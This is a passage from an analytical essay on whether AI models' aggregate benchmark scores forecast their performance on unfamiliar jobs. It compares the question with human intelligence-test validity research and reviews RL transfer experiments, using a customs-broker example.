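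The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused all the increase. As a check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software that doesn't use AI. These developers' commits rose 23%, perhaps partly because people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. The app figures are also ambiguous, because the new apps may be poor or users may not have found them yet.

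One part of the study does link results to the strength of the model. Among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues think that better models caused the rise. That would support using aggregate scores as forecasts, but the comparison covers only three models, with a few weeks of data on the last. It also measures commits, which rose far more than software releases did.

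### A study large enough to estimate the correlation

None of these studies can estimate how well an aggregate score predicts outcomes in use. Patwardhan and colleagues compared seven models, Wan and colleagues ten, METR's maintainers five, and Kirgis and colleagues two. Demirer and colleagues had data on many developers but compared kinds of tools, and most developers in their data could have used several models. Suppose a study found a correlation of 0.7 between aggregate scores and clients' acceptance rates. If both follow a bell curve, the uncertainty depends on the number of models as follows:

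| Number of models | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

With five models, the data would be compatible with almost anything. Thirty would be enough to tell a useful score from a useless one.

Each model also needs enough jobs, because chance variation in its acceptance rate hides part of any real relationship. The correlation a study can expect to see is

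observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variance in measured acceptance rates that comes from real differences between models. Suppose the true rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the true correlation with the aggregate score is 0.8. With 20 jobs per model, reliability is about 0.49 and the study would find a correlation of about 0.56. With 100 jobs per model, these figures rise to 0.83 and 0.73.

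A good study might therefore give 30 models 100 live jobs each. The models should come from several developers and from the same few months, so that release date alone can't predict most of the differences in performance. A group of customs brokers could assign incoming shipments to models at random, give each model the same tools and instructions, and have staff check every declaration without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers would publish their forecasts before the work began. They would then record how many declarations needed correction, which ones customs rejected and how long the checks took.

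For each failure, staff could note whether the model had the information it needed, then try again with clearer instructions. If the second attempt succeeded, the problem was probably an unstated requirement or poor use of the tool. If the model kept failing despite having everything it needed, it probably lacked an ability, and the researchers could check whether they could have predicted this from its aggregate score. The resulting correlation would apply only to customs work. To find out whether the score forecasts success on new task types, researchers would have to repeat the study in several unrelated kinds of work.

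## Human general intelligence and unfamiliar jobs

Nobody has yet followed 30 AI models through 100 live jobs each, but psychologists have compared people's test scores with their performance at work in hundreds of studies. Their results supply a well-known argument for trusting an aggregate capability score on new task types:

1. A person's score on a general mental test forecasts performance in jobs that the test never sampled.
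2. AI models' benchmark scores have a general factor, as people's test scores do.
3. Therefore a model's aggregate score forecasts its performance in jobs that no benchmark sampled.

Intelligence tests predict people's job performance, but this supports a similar forecast for AI models only if the tests work for reasons that also hold for models. Even for people, the tests are only modest predictors, and the estimates in recent reviews are well below the figure psychologists relied on for decades.

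### How well test scores forecast job performance

A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gives a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance. The figure comes from studies in which the US Employment Service compared workers' scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery with their supervisors' ratings. The service wanted a separate set of tests for each job, but Hunter used the general ability score that the battery also gave.

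*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces how Hunter arrived at a correlation of 0.51. For jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation in the raw data was 0.28. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, so Hunter assumed they had a reliability of 0.60 and divided the correlation by the square root of 0.60, which gave 0.36. He then corrected for range restriction, since people who have been hired usually differ less in ability than applicants do. This raised the correlation to 0.51.

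Sackett and colleagues reject the range correction, which assumes that test scores vary 1.5 times as much among applicants as among the workers hired. But employers had chosen these workers without using the scores, for example by interview. Interviews narrow the spread of test scores only if interviewers tend to pick people who would have scored well. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues found between hiring methods were around 0.5. At that level, the spread among workers is about 90% of the spread among applicants, unless employers reject more than nine applicants in ten. Hunter's correction would be justified only if the hiring method correlated with the test at 0.8 or more.

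Dropping the correction brings the estimate back to 0.36. Sackett and colleagues reached 0.31 by including jobs at every level of complexity, later studies of the same battery and two European reviews. The largest range correction they consider plausible would raise this only to 0.34, or to 0.36 if supervisors' ratings are less reliable than they assumed. The correlation also varies across settings, and their figures imply that it is below 0.13 in about one in ten.

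The correlation is even lower in newer data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

| Estimate | Correlation | Variance explained | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
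| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

The last column assumes a bell curve, and guessing would get 50%.

Several psychologists dispute the lower figures. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend range corrections for studies of current employees and deny that the correlation is much lower than earlier reviews reported. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, also challenge the case against correcting. Cucina and Hayes (2023) argue that a lower correlation leads to several paradoxes. Sackett's team replies in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it favours correction when the necessary data exist, but that studies often don't report how employers chose the workers. The dispute continued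 in 2025, when several of the critics jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

Sackett's objection seems right about the Employment Service studies, because a hiring method that correlated with the test at 0.8 would have been almost an ability test itself. The true figure could still be somewhat above 0.31 where employers did select strongly on ability. Even at 0.51, a test would rank the wrong worker higher in a third of pairs.

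General ability predicts performance better in complex jobs. Schmidt and Hunter give a correlation of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled ones. If Hunter's range correction was the same at both levels, removing it would lower these to about 0.43 and 0.16, still a large difference. Schmidt and Hunter also report a correlation of 0.56 with success in job training. Their explanation is that general ability helps people at work mainly by helping them learn the job.

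### When the job is new to the worker

Most of the workers in the Employment Service studies already had the job when they took the test, so the work was not new to them, even though the test contained nothing about it. Experiments on learning more closely resemble the situation of someone facing unfamiliar work.

Phillip Ackerman's experiments in the 1980s showed that practice can change how strongly general ability correlates with performance. When a task has fixed rules, such as always pressing the same key for the same signal, the correlation is strongest at the start and weakens as people learn to respond automatically. It persists if the task keeps changing in ways that prevent people from relying on habit. For standard forms, a new customs clerk's general ability would therefore matter most in the first weeks, but it would continue to matter for mixed cargo that needs fresh thought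 each time.

Most jobs probably have enough variety that test scores still predict performance among experienced workers. Among about 10,000 people in 31 US military occupations, the correlation between test scores and job performance hardly changed with experience.

A model that saw thousands of customs forms in training may resemble the experienced clerk. Its aggregate score could then be a poor predictor of how well it handles standard forms, but a better predictor for unusual shipments. This is only a conjecture from the human results, but the broker could test it by scoring routine and unusual declarations separately.

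General mental ability is less helpful when the rules of a task change without warning. In *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change*, Lang and Bliese (2009) had people practise a complex decision-making task, then changed it and measured how far each person's performance dropped straight afterwards and how fast it recovered. Performance dropped more for people with high scores on the ability test than for those with low scores, and there was no evidence that high scorers relearned the task faster.

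Someone whose score drops more when the rules change can still end up ahead. Suppose one person's score drops from 80 to 65 and another's from 60 to 55. The first has lost three times as much but is still ahead by 10 points, down from 20. Someone who fitted their methods closely to the old rules may lose more because more of their score depended on those rules.

This may explain why studies of teams seem to find the opposite. In *Adaptation of teams in response to unforeseen change*, 64 three-person teams made decisions for three hours, and one of their communication channels began to fail halfway through. Teams with higher cognitive ability adapted better. *Team adaptation and postchange performance* (LePine, 2003) likewise found that such teams performed better after an unexpected change, partly because they reorganised their members' roles more effectively. LePine compared teams' performance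 after the change, whereas Lang and Bliese separated the drop in performance from the level people had reached before it. Teams can also reassign work, which a person working alone can't do. A later experiment, *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance*, suggests that the effect of ability also depends on the goal people are pursuing.

General ability therefore seems to predict who will do well at a new job better than it predicts who will cope best when that job suddenly changes. If the same is true of AI models, a trial on past declarations could correctly identify the best model but overstate how far ahead it would be after customs officials rewrite the rules. No comparable experiment has established whether AI models follow this pattern.

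### Test-takers that are related to one another

In a hiring study, researchers can infer little about one worker's score from another's, but AI models are much less independent. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies methods from human intelligence testing to 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, and that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

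Related models make a sample less informative than it looks. Suppose a study has 60 models from ten families of six, and models in the same family correlate at 0.9 on both the aggregate score and success at work. For estimating the link between score and success, the 60 models are equivalent to about 12 unrelated ones. If the study found a correlation of 0.7 between the two, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, compared with 0.54 to 0.81 for 60 unrelated models.

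Steady progress over time also accounts for some of the agreement between benchmarks. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on the five benchmarks that Krakauer studied most closely. When he removed a straight-line trend from the scores of the 19 models with complete results, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

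Zhu also removed the trend, but that doesn't remove the effect of shared training data. If two models learned the same things from the same websites, both may answer history and law questions well from that material. Their scores then wouldn't be evidence of an underlying ability that would help with customs work.

### Practising for the test

The workers in the Employment Service studies had little reason to prepare for the test, since employers did not use the results to hire them. AI developers, by contrast, advertise their models' benchmark scores, and Krakauer notes that developers optimise models for benchmarks they know about.

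Preparation that raises test scores without improving job performance makes the scores a weaker forecast of it. Suppose that models' aggregate scores reflect general ability plus preparation that helps only on benchmarks, and that preparation is unrelated to ability and has half its variance. The score's correlation with ability is then √(1 ÷ 1.5), or 0.82. A correlation of 0.31 with job performance, the size found in humans, would fall to 0.25.

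The loss is worse among models of similar ability. If the standard deviation of ability falls to 30% of its earlier value while that of preparation stays the same, the score's correlation with ability falls to 0.39. Most of the score differences in such a group would reflect how much developers had prepared their models for the benchmarks.

Some preparation carries over to other tasks. A developer who trains a model on thousands of programming problems to improve a benchmark score will probably also make the model better at programming. The human analogy is weaker here because psychologists can usually assume that a person wasn't educated in order to score well on the test, whereas a model may have been trained partly for that purpose.

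### Whether a score means the same for every model

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Two people with the same ability then have the same expected score on each part of the test, whichever group they belong to. In an item response model, each question must have the same difficulty and slope in every group. Researchers check this by fitting the model to each group separately, then seeing whether requiring the same values for all groups makes the fit noticeably worse.

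Suppose two models have the same ability, but one was trained on the answer format used by four of the ten benchmarks in an index, and this practice raises its scores on those four as much as one extra unit of ability would. With a slope of 1 and a difficulty equal to the models' real ability, the practised model gets 73% on those benchmarks and the other gets 50%. An index built on the assumption of invariance would put the practised model about 0.4 units ahead. On a new task of the same difficulty, it would forecast success rates of 60% and 50%, although both models' real rate would be 50%.

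Something like this happened in Wang and Heckel's mathematics tests, where brief practice with a benchmark's format almost eliminated the lead that one group of models had held. Before the practice, equal scores would not have meant equal mathematical ability. The different strengths of Claude and Gemini models may be another example, although a real difference in a second ability can look the same as a failure of invariance.

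A full test of invariance usually needs scores from hundreds of test-takers in each group. No leading AI developer has released that many distinct models, and combining several years of releases would mix generations that may not be comparable. Analysts therefore have to assume invariance much more often than psychologists do.

The choice of tests may also affect the general factor more in models than in people. Krakauer cites research that found correlations above 0.95 between general factors from independently designed sets of human tests. For AI models, he first used five benchmarks, which had almost equal weights in the first principal component (the general factor). After he added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the weight of the programming benchmark HumanEval fell from 0.45 to 0.20, while the knowledge-heavy benchmarks had weights of 0.44 to 0.47. Only nine models had scores on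 all six benchmarks, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac asked whether the general factor they found in language models was intelligence. In Krakauer's summary, they argue that benchmark results justify describing models in terms of achievement, meaning what the models have learned. They propose the term "artificial general achievement" and compare it to crystallised intelligence, the psychologist Raymond Cattell's term for acquired knowledge and skills. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

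Ilić and Gignac's data could hardly have shown much else, since most of their tests consisted of exam questions. A model can answer such questions correctly by remembering facts, by reasoning, or both, and the score doesn't show which. Their description fits the models they studied, but rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, which comes closer to testing fluid intelligence, suggests that it may be out of date for today's models.

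The distinction between ability and achievement matters because a forecast for a new type of task depends on how a model handles what it has not learned. Yet achievement can be the better predictor. In Sackett and colleagues' review, job knowledge tests correlated with job performance at 0.40, compared with 0.31 for general ability tests.

Those tests covered knowledge that the job required. The underlying review contained 164 studies, including some that tested people on knowledge irrelevant to their jobs, such as mechanical aptitude for stenographers. The average raw correlation was 0.31 in the 59 studies with job-specific tests and 0.22 in all 164. If every study counts equally, the other 105 must have averaged about 0.17.

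If a model's aggregate score mostly measures achievement, how well it predicts performance on a new job depends on whether the benchmarks cover what the job requires. Knowledge of history and medicine won't help much with tariff codes. A customs broker choosing between models might learn more from a short exam on customs law than from a large difference in aggregate score, though a model that passed could still fail at other parts of the job, such as finding a missing invoice.

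### What connects the test to the job

A mental test can forecast performance in many jobs because tests and jobs draw on some of the same abilities. In people, these abilities develop together, since everyone has the same basic kind of brain and schools teach almost everyone to read, do arithmetic and follow instructions. Workers also share abilities that the test doesn't measure. Nearly every applicant for a clerk's job can remember yesterday's conversation, recognise a form from a bad photocopy and ask a colleague for help. Because applicants differ so little in these abilities, leaving them out of the test has little effect on its forecasts.

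Models may lack some of the abilities that employers take for granted. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI agent did all the engineering for two research projects but gave up on promising ideas too early. Human researchers usually develop engineering skills and judgement during the same years of training, whereas a developer can train a model for one without the other. Even so, a person with equally strong engineering skills would not necessarily have had better judgement than the agent.

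Model size is another reason performance correlates across tasks, and it has no close human equivalent. Kearns points out that performance in human populations doesn't follow the scaling laws that link a language model's performance to its size. If size improves customs work as much as it improves benchmark scores, it will help the forecast, but it won't help the broker choose between two models of the same size trained for different work.

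Schmidt and Hunter argue that general ability forecasts job performance mainly because more able people learn the job faster after they are hired. Many AI models have fixed parameters once in use. They can learn from instructions and examples within a single task, but a correction doesn't carry over to the next task unless the harness saves it or someone trains the model again. If part of the human correlation comes from months of learning on the job, that part may not apply to a model that keeps no record of its work.

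### How much of the human result carries over

The human studies make it reasonable to expect some positive correlation between aggregate scores and performance on unfamiliar work, but they give no reason to expect it to be nearly as strong as the correlations between benchmarks. People's test scores also have a strong general factor, yet they correlate only moderately with job performance. A larger general factor in models is therefore weak evidence that their scores will forecast success at work.

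We can roughly estimate what a human-sized correlation would mean for the broker by assuming a bell curve. If the correlation between aggregate score and success with declarations is 0.31, a model that scores one standard deviation above another would do better on declarations 59% of the time, and a model that scores two standard deviations above would do better 68% of the time. At a correlation of 0.51, these figures would be 66% and 80%.

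The true correlation between general scores and performance on an unfamiliar job could be higher for models than for people. Models released several years apart can differ far more than applicants for the same job, and they don't have bad weeks or lose interest in the work. Researchers can also give every model the same tasks, whereas supervisors usually rate workers who have done different things. But preparation for benchmarks, missing abilities and shared training data could lower the correlation, especially among models released at about the same time. The human studies can't show which of these effects is larger.

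Intelligence test scores are even less useful for predicting how well someone will do an unfamiliar job. An employer can infer from a correlation that high scorers tend to do better, but not whether the best of them will get half the work right or nearly all of it. Employers find that out during training and the first months of work.

The broker could find this out sooner for a model. For people, the closest thing to a trial is a work sample test, in which they do part of the job. Sackett and colleagues put the test's correlation with job performance at only 0.33, hardly higher than that of a general ability test. Nearly all the studies behind that figure tested current employees, so it doesn't show how well a work sample forecasts a new employee's later performance. A new employee also keeps learning after the test, whereas a model doesn't if its parameters and harness stay the same. The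 broker could also test a model on hundreds of recent declarations, far more than a person could complete in a test. The model's success rate should be a good guide to its later work, as long as the shipments and rules stay similar.

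## One underlying ability or many trained separately

Tests forecast people's performance in unfamiliar jobs because tests and jobs draw on some of the same abilities. It is less clear why AI models' scores on different benchmarks rise together, and the reason determines what an aggregate capability score can forecast. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham describes two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent".

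In the deep case, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything, including tasks they never considered. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and each takes unrelated work to improve. Developers improve many of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. A new model would then be better at customs declarations only if somebody had paid for work on that ability too.

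AI history has examples that resemble each case. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of web text, yet beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

### Why correlations fit both explanations

The scores below are invented. Four models, released one after another, take coding and mathematics benchmarks and then a customs test that none of them was trained for.

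| Release | Coding | Mathematics | Customs, deep case | Customs, contingent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 24 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 26 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 26 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 24 |

Coding and mathematics scores rise together in the deep case because both depend on one ability, and in the contingent case because the developer put more work into each of them for every release. More computing power for training could also raise both. The two scores correlate at 0.96 in both cases, so a factor analysis of them would give the same result. But their average correlates with the customs score at 0.98 in the deep case and at 0 in the contingent case.

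### A component that separates Claude from other models

Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score using those of the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. Burnham interprets this component as general capability, but such a component should appear whether models have one underlying ability or many trained separately.

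A weaker second component separated agent tasks from mathematics and vision. Its weights were positive for benchmarks of office work, operating a desktop computer and building factories in a video game, and negative for two benchmarks involving images or video and for the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

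Burnham suggests that Anthropic's work on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps, did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The contingent case would predict this. But he compared the component with components from random data of the same shape and calls its statistical significance borderline. He says it isn't very strong evidence.

His way of filling in missing scores may also have exaggerated the pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores are estimated mostly from theirs. Scores could also depend mostly on one underlying ability and still show a weak second component, if developers can shift a model's strengths a little.

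### Giving every model the same preparation

Models' scores on a benchmark may differ because some developers prepared their models for that kind of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that such preparation distorts comparisons between models, even though it is different from cheating with leaked test questions. One remedy is to give every model the same preparation before testing it.

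Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using example questions that were not in the test, which gave them 1,464 trained models. The rankings then agreed much more closely for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks taken as a whole:

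| | Tested as released | After the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall correlation between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties | 76% | 88% |
| Kendall correlation between the mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

The extra training doesn't seem to have created this agreement. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this text before the extra training had an average Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it, so the models must already have differed in something general.

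Wang and Heckel found a related effect on a medical diagnosis benchmark that had no training set. Models scored low at first, but after brief practice they were about as accurate as doctors. They apparently had most of the ability they needed but were unfamiliar with the task.

These results favour the deep case for what models can do after practice. They also show that unequal preparation explains much of the disagreement between rankings of models as released. A broker who could train several models on past declarations could rely more on a general ranking than one who had to use the models as released, though many commercial providers don't make such training easy.

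The models in Zhang and colleagues' study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks are more likely to rank models similarly when the models differ so much in size. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests. The researchers excluded six benchmarks on which the extra training had gone wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. The study therefore provides little evidence about leading models of similar ability, or about tasks that are hard to teach.

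### Whether training on one task improves others

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct test. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. If one ability governs everything, training on one task should also improve performance on others. A rough measure is

transfer rate = average gain on other tasks ÷ gain on the trained task

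If all the tasks have similar scales, the rate should be about 1 in the deep case and 0 in the contingent case.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in one environment at a time, such as a shopping website or a simulated household, and tested them in four others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a command line would respond to an agent's actions, then tested its predictions for software projects, web searches and calls to other tools.

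| Experiment | Gain on trained task | Average gain on other tasks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 50.7 points | 3.3 points | 0.07 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 41.5 points | 3.4 points | 0.08 |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | 14.2 points | 9.4 points | 0.66 |

The low rates may partly reflect the large gains that Xi and colleagues' models made by learning how each environment worked. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Knowing which commands a shopping site accepts helps with other shopping tasks but not with household ones. Training the larger model in BabyAI, a simple grid world, even lowered its shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%.

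The high rate may arise partly because all four tests in the Qwen study involve the same basic task, predicting what an environment will do next. Gains on the other three appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may have learned what the task required as well as general facts about how computers respond. The result also comes from the model's developer.

Experiments on reasoning similarly show that gains depend on how closely tasks are related. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task used in training and fell by an average of 3.19 on others. Part of that average fall came from one coding model that lost 23 points outside its field. In a controlled experiment with a small model, training on mathematics helped with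 coding and vice versa, but neither helped with questions in fields such as law and medicine.

Pretraining data may also affect which gains from reinforcement learning carry over between subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on six subjects separately. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when trained on another subject, but they improved substantially at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables only when trained on those subjects. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics, coding and science in pretraining, and that training on any subject helped them use it.

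Cheng and colleagues also compared their model trained on all six subjects with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers had trained mainly on mathematics. Both models have 32 billion parameters. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam (47.5% against 34.9%), but far lower on a set of logic puzzles (0.5% against 45.2%), so ranking the two by their mathematics scores would have given the wrong order for logic.

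Training on all six subjects together worked about as well for each as training on that subject alone. This fits the contingent case, because a developer could add many abilities to one model without sacrificing others. But the result doesn't show that the mixture helps with tasks outside those subjects. On two collections of such tasks, Cheng and colleagues' smaller model did worse than a competing model trained mainly on science and mathematics. Their larger model scored higher than its competitors on both, but by only 0.2 points on one of them.

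In other experiments, training transferred between tasks with a similar structure. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a model to haggle in one marketplace raised its score in another from 0.17 to 0.49, the largest gain between any two of the paper's six social tasks. Skill with a tool can carry over more widely. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained to run code while solving mathematics problems also used code effectively on other kinds of reasoning. But *Gym-V* (2026), which covers visual puzzles and games, warns that narrow training can teach a default strategy that fails elsewhere.

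Even large gains on one task often bring little or no improvement on others, which is evidence against explaining performance by one underlying ability alone. But gains do sometimes transfer, so abilities don't seem to be entirely separate either. Most of the models in these experiments were small, and many of the experiments trained them on only one kind of task. Leading developers train much larger models on far more varied tasks, so gains could transfer more often in their models than these results suggest.

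### What developers pay for

Developers' spending suggests they don't expect one kind of training to improve everything. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI developers and from companies that build training environments. Mathematics and coding came first, but demand is growing for office work such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making spreadsheets. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that the skills models learn from them don't transfer as well to other tasks.

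Most of the tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and one interviewee cited a price of about $300,000 for a realistic copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. The Information, a news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, that would pay for 500,000 to 5 million tasks. If practice at mathematics improved office work just as well, developers would have little reason to pay for copies of office software.

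However, developers may need varied tasks to improve a general ability, much as a student needs varied exercises to learn a subject. Burnham acknowledges that reinforcement learning could transfer very well even if developers buy specialised environments. Spending on environments is also small compared with spending on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

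Even in the contingent case, models could keep improving at a wide range of tasks for as long as developers kept paying for the training. The broker might benefit from training on other office software, because filling in customs forms also involves copying figures between documents and correcting rejected entries. That training would be less likely to teach a model tariff codes.

### Forecasting with a mixture

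The evidence best fits a mixture of the two explanations. Models seem to differ in a general ability that helps them learn many tasks, but the performance of a released model also depends on which tasks its developers chose to train it on. The usefulness of a forecast therefore depends on how much of a model's lead on benchmarks carries over to the new task.

Suppose one model leads another by 10 points on benchmarks. On a new task, the gap between them also depends on how well each model's training happened to prepare it, which shifts the gap up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. If these shifts follow a bell curve, the chance that the leading model also does better on the new task is:

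| Share of the lead that carries over | Expected lead on the new task | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 84% |
| 50% | 5 points | 69% |
| 10% | 1 point | 54% |
| None | 0 points | 50% |

If only a small part of an aggregate score reflects general ability, the score can still predict which models will do better on a new task slightly more accurately than guessing. It would be much less reliable for predicting how well a model will do, because a 10-point gain on benchmarks could come with anything from no gain to a 10-point gain on the new task.

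### A test that could settle the question

Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models haven't encountered in training, then checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. If models have one underlying ability (the deep case), the correlation should be about as high as those between existing benchmarks. If their abilities were trained separately (the contingent case), it should be close to zero. Burnham argues that this test is hard to run.

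Outsiders don't know what models saw in training. A task may seem unusual to its designer even though a developer has bought thousands of similar ones. A high correlation could then look like evidence for an underlying ability when it came from practice that the strongest models all received.

Benchmarks on which top models do badly probably attract more attention. If researchers invented 20 unusual tests and people heard only about the two on which leading models failed, general capability would seem to forecast performance on new kinds of tasks less well than it does. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the matter by itself, because its designers set out to make it hard for AI.

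Researchers could reduce both problems by using models with published training data and by committing in advance to report every test. But few leading developers publish their training data, so the clearest results would probably come from models weaker than those most buyers use.

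## Whether the forecasts survive a change in training methods

Analysts estimate a benchmark's difficulty and slope from existing models, then apply those estimates to models that may have been trained differently. A formula that fitted earlier models well can therefore give misleading forecasts when the dominant training method changes.

The clearest recent change in training methods began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Earlier models got most of their capability from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Reasoning models also get a large share of theirs from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

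### Equal scores from different recipes

Psychologists call it differential item functioning when people from two groups have equal ability but different chances of answering a question correctly. It is a failure of measurement invariance in a particular question. For AI models, the groups can be models trained with different methods, and the question can be a whole benchmark.

Suppose an index has four benchmarks, and an analyst has estimated from older models that each has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1. Model P, trained with the older methods, has an ability of 1 on all four. Model R has an ability of 0, but reinforcement learning has raised that by 2 on the two benchmarks that reward long reasoning.

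| Benchmark | Model P | Model R |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 50% | 73% |
| Programming contests | 50% | 73% |
| Recalling facts | 50% | 27% |
| Following instructions | 50% | 27% |

Both models average 50%, so both get an aggregate capability score of 1 and the same forecast for any other task. If a new task of difficulty 1 depends on recalling tariff codes, the forecast of 50% is right for Model P but nearly double what Model R achieves.

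An analyst who estimated the difficulties from models like R would get 0 for mathematics and 2 for recall. The problem would remain as models improved. A later reasoning model with two more units of ability would score 95% on mathematics and 73% on recall. Its aggregate score would be about 2.7, and the forecast from the old difficulties would be 84% for both.

A change in training methods affects the predicted ranking of models less than their predicted scores. If reinforcement learning raises every reasoning model's score on a benchmark by the same amount, the aggregate score still ranks those models correctly on all four benchmarks. The ranking goes wrong when someone compares a reasoning model with an older one, as a customs broker would when deciding whether to upgrade.

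### Which benchmarks jumped

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek-R1 the clearest documented example of the new training recipe. DeepSeek first trained its base model on more than 100,000 heavily filtered reasoning samples from an earlier model. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A later stage combined such problems with training towards answers that people prefer.

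DeepSeek also had a model without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base. Comparing the two is close to a controlled experiment on all training after pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 did much better than V3 on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while V3 remained better at following instructions. In science and technical subjects, R1's gain over V3 was smaller on MMLU than on the harder MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek attributes this to V3 already scoring close to the maximum on MMLU.

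The logistic formula already allows for a ceiling like that, so it is not differential item functioning. The lower score on instruction following is harder to explain, because a rise in one shared ability can't lower a score on any benchmark with a positive slope. DeepSeek suggests that the two models had different training priorities, so reinforcement learning on reasoning may not have damaged the skill.

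*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a narrower experiment. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on mathematics problems of varying difficulty but had a negligible effect on other tasks.

### Forecasting new models from old ones

Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues used to forecast GPT-4's agent scores, include an explicit assumption about training methods:

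capability = efficiency × log(training compute) + starting level

log-odds of success on a task = weighted sum of capabilities + constant

Efficiency and starting level can differ between families of models, but the weights and constant in the lower formula are the same for all of them. A new training method may therefore get more capability from the same computing power, but it shouldn't change how well a model with given capabilities performs on a task.

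Forecasting from several capabilities offers some protection, since a jump in mathematics and coding can raise one of them without raising the others, but only if the benchmarks can measure the jump. Ruan and colleagues measured mathematics with GSM8K, on which even a small reasoning model now scores about 90%, so it can no longer show how far ahead the strongest models are. Their reported checks on new models also stop in September 2024, the month the first reasoning models appeared.

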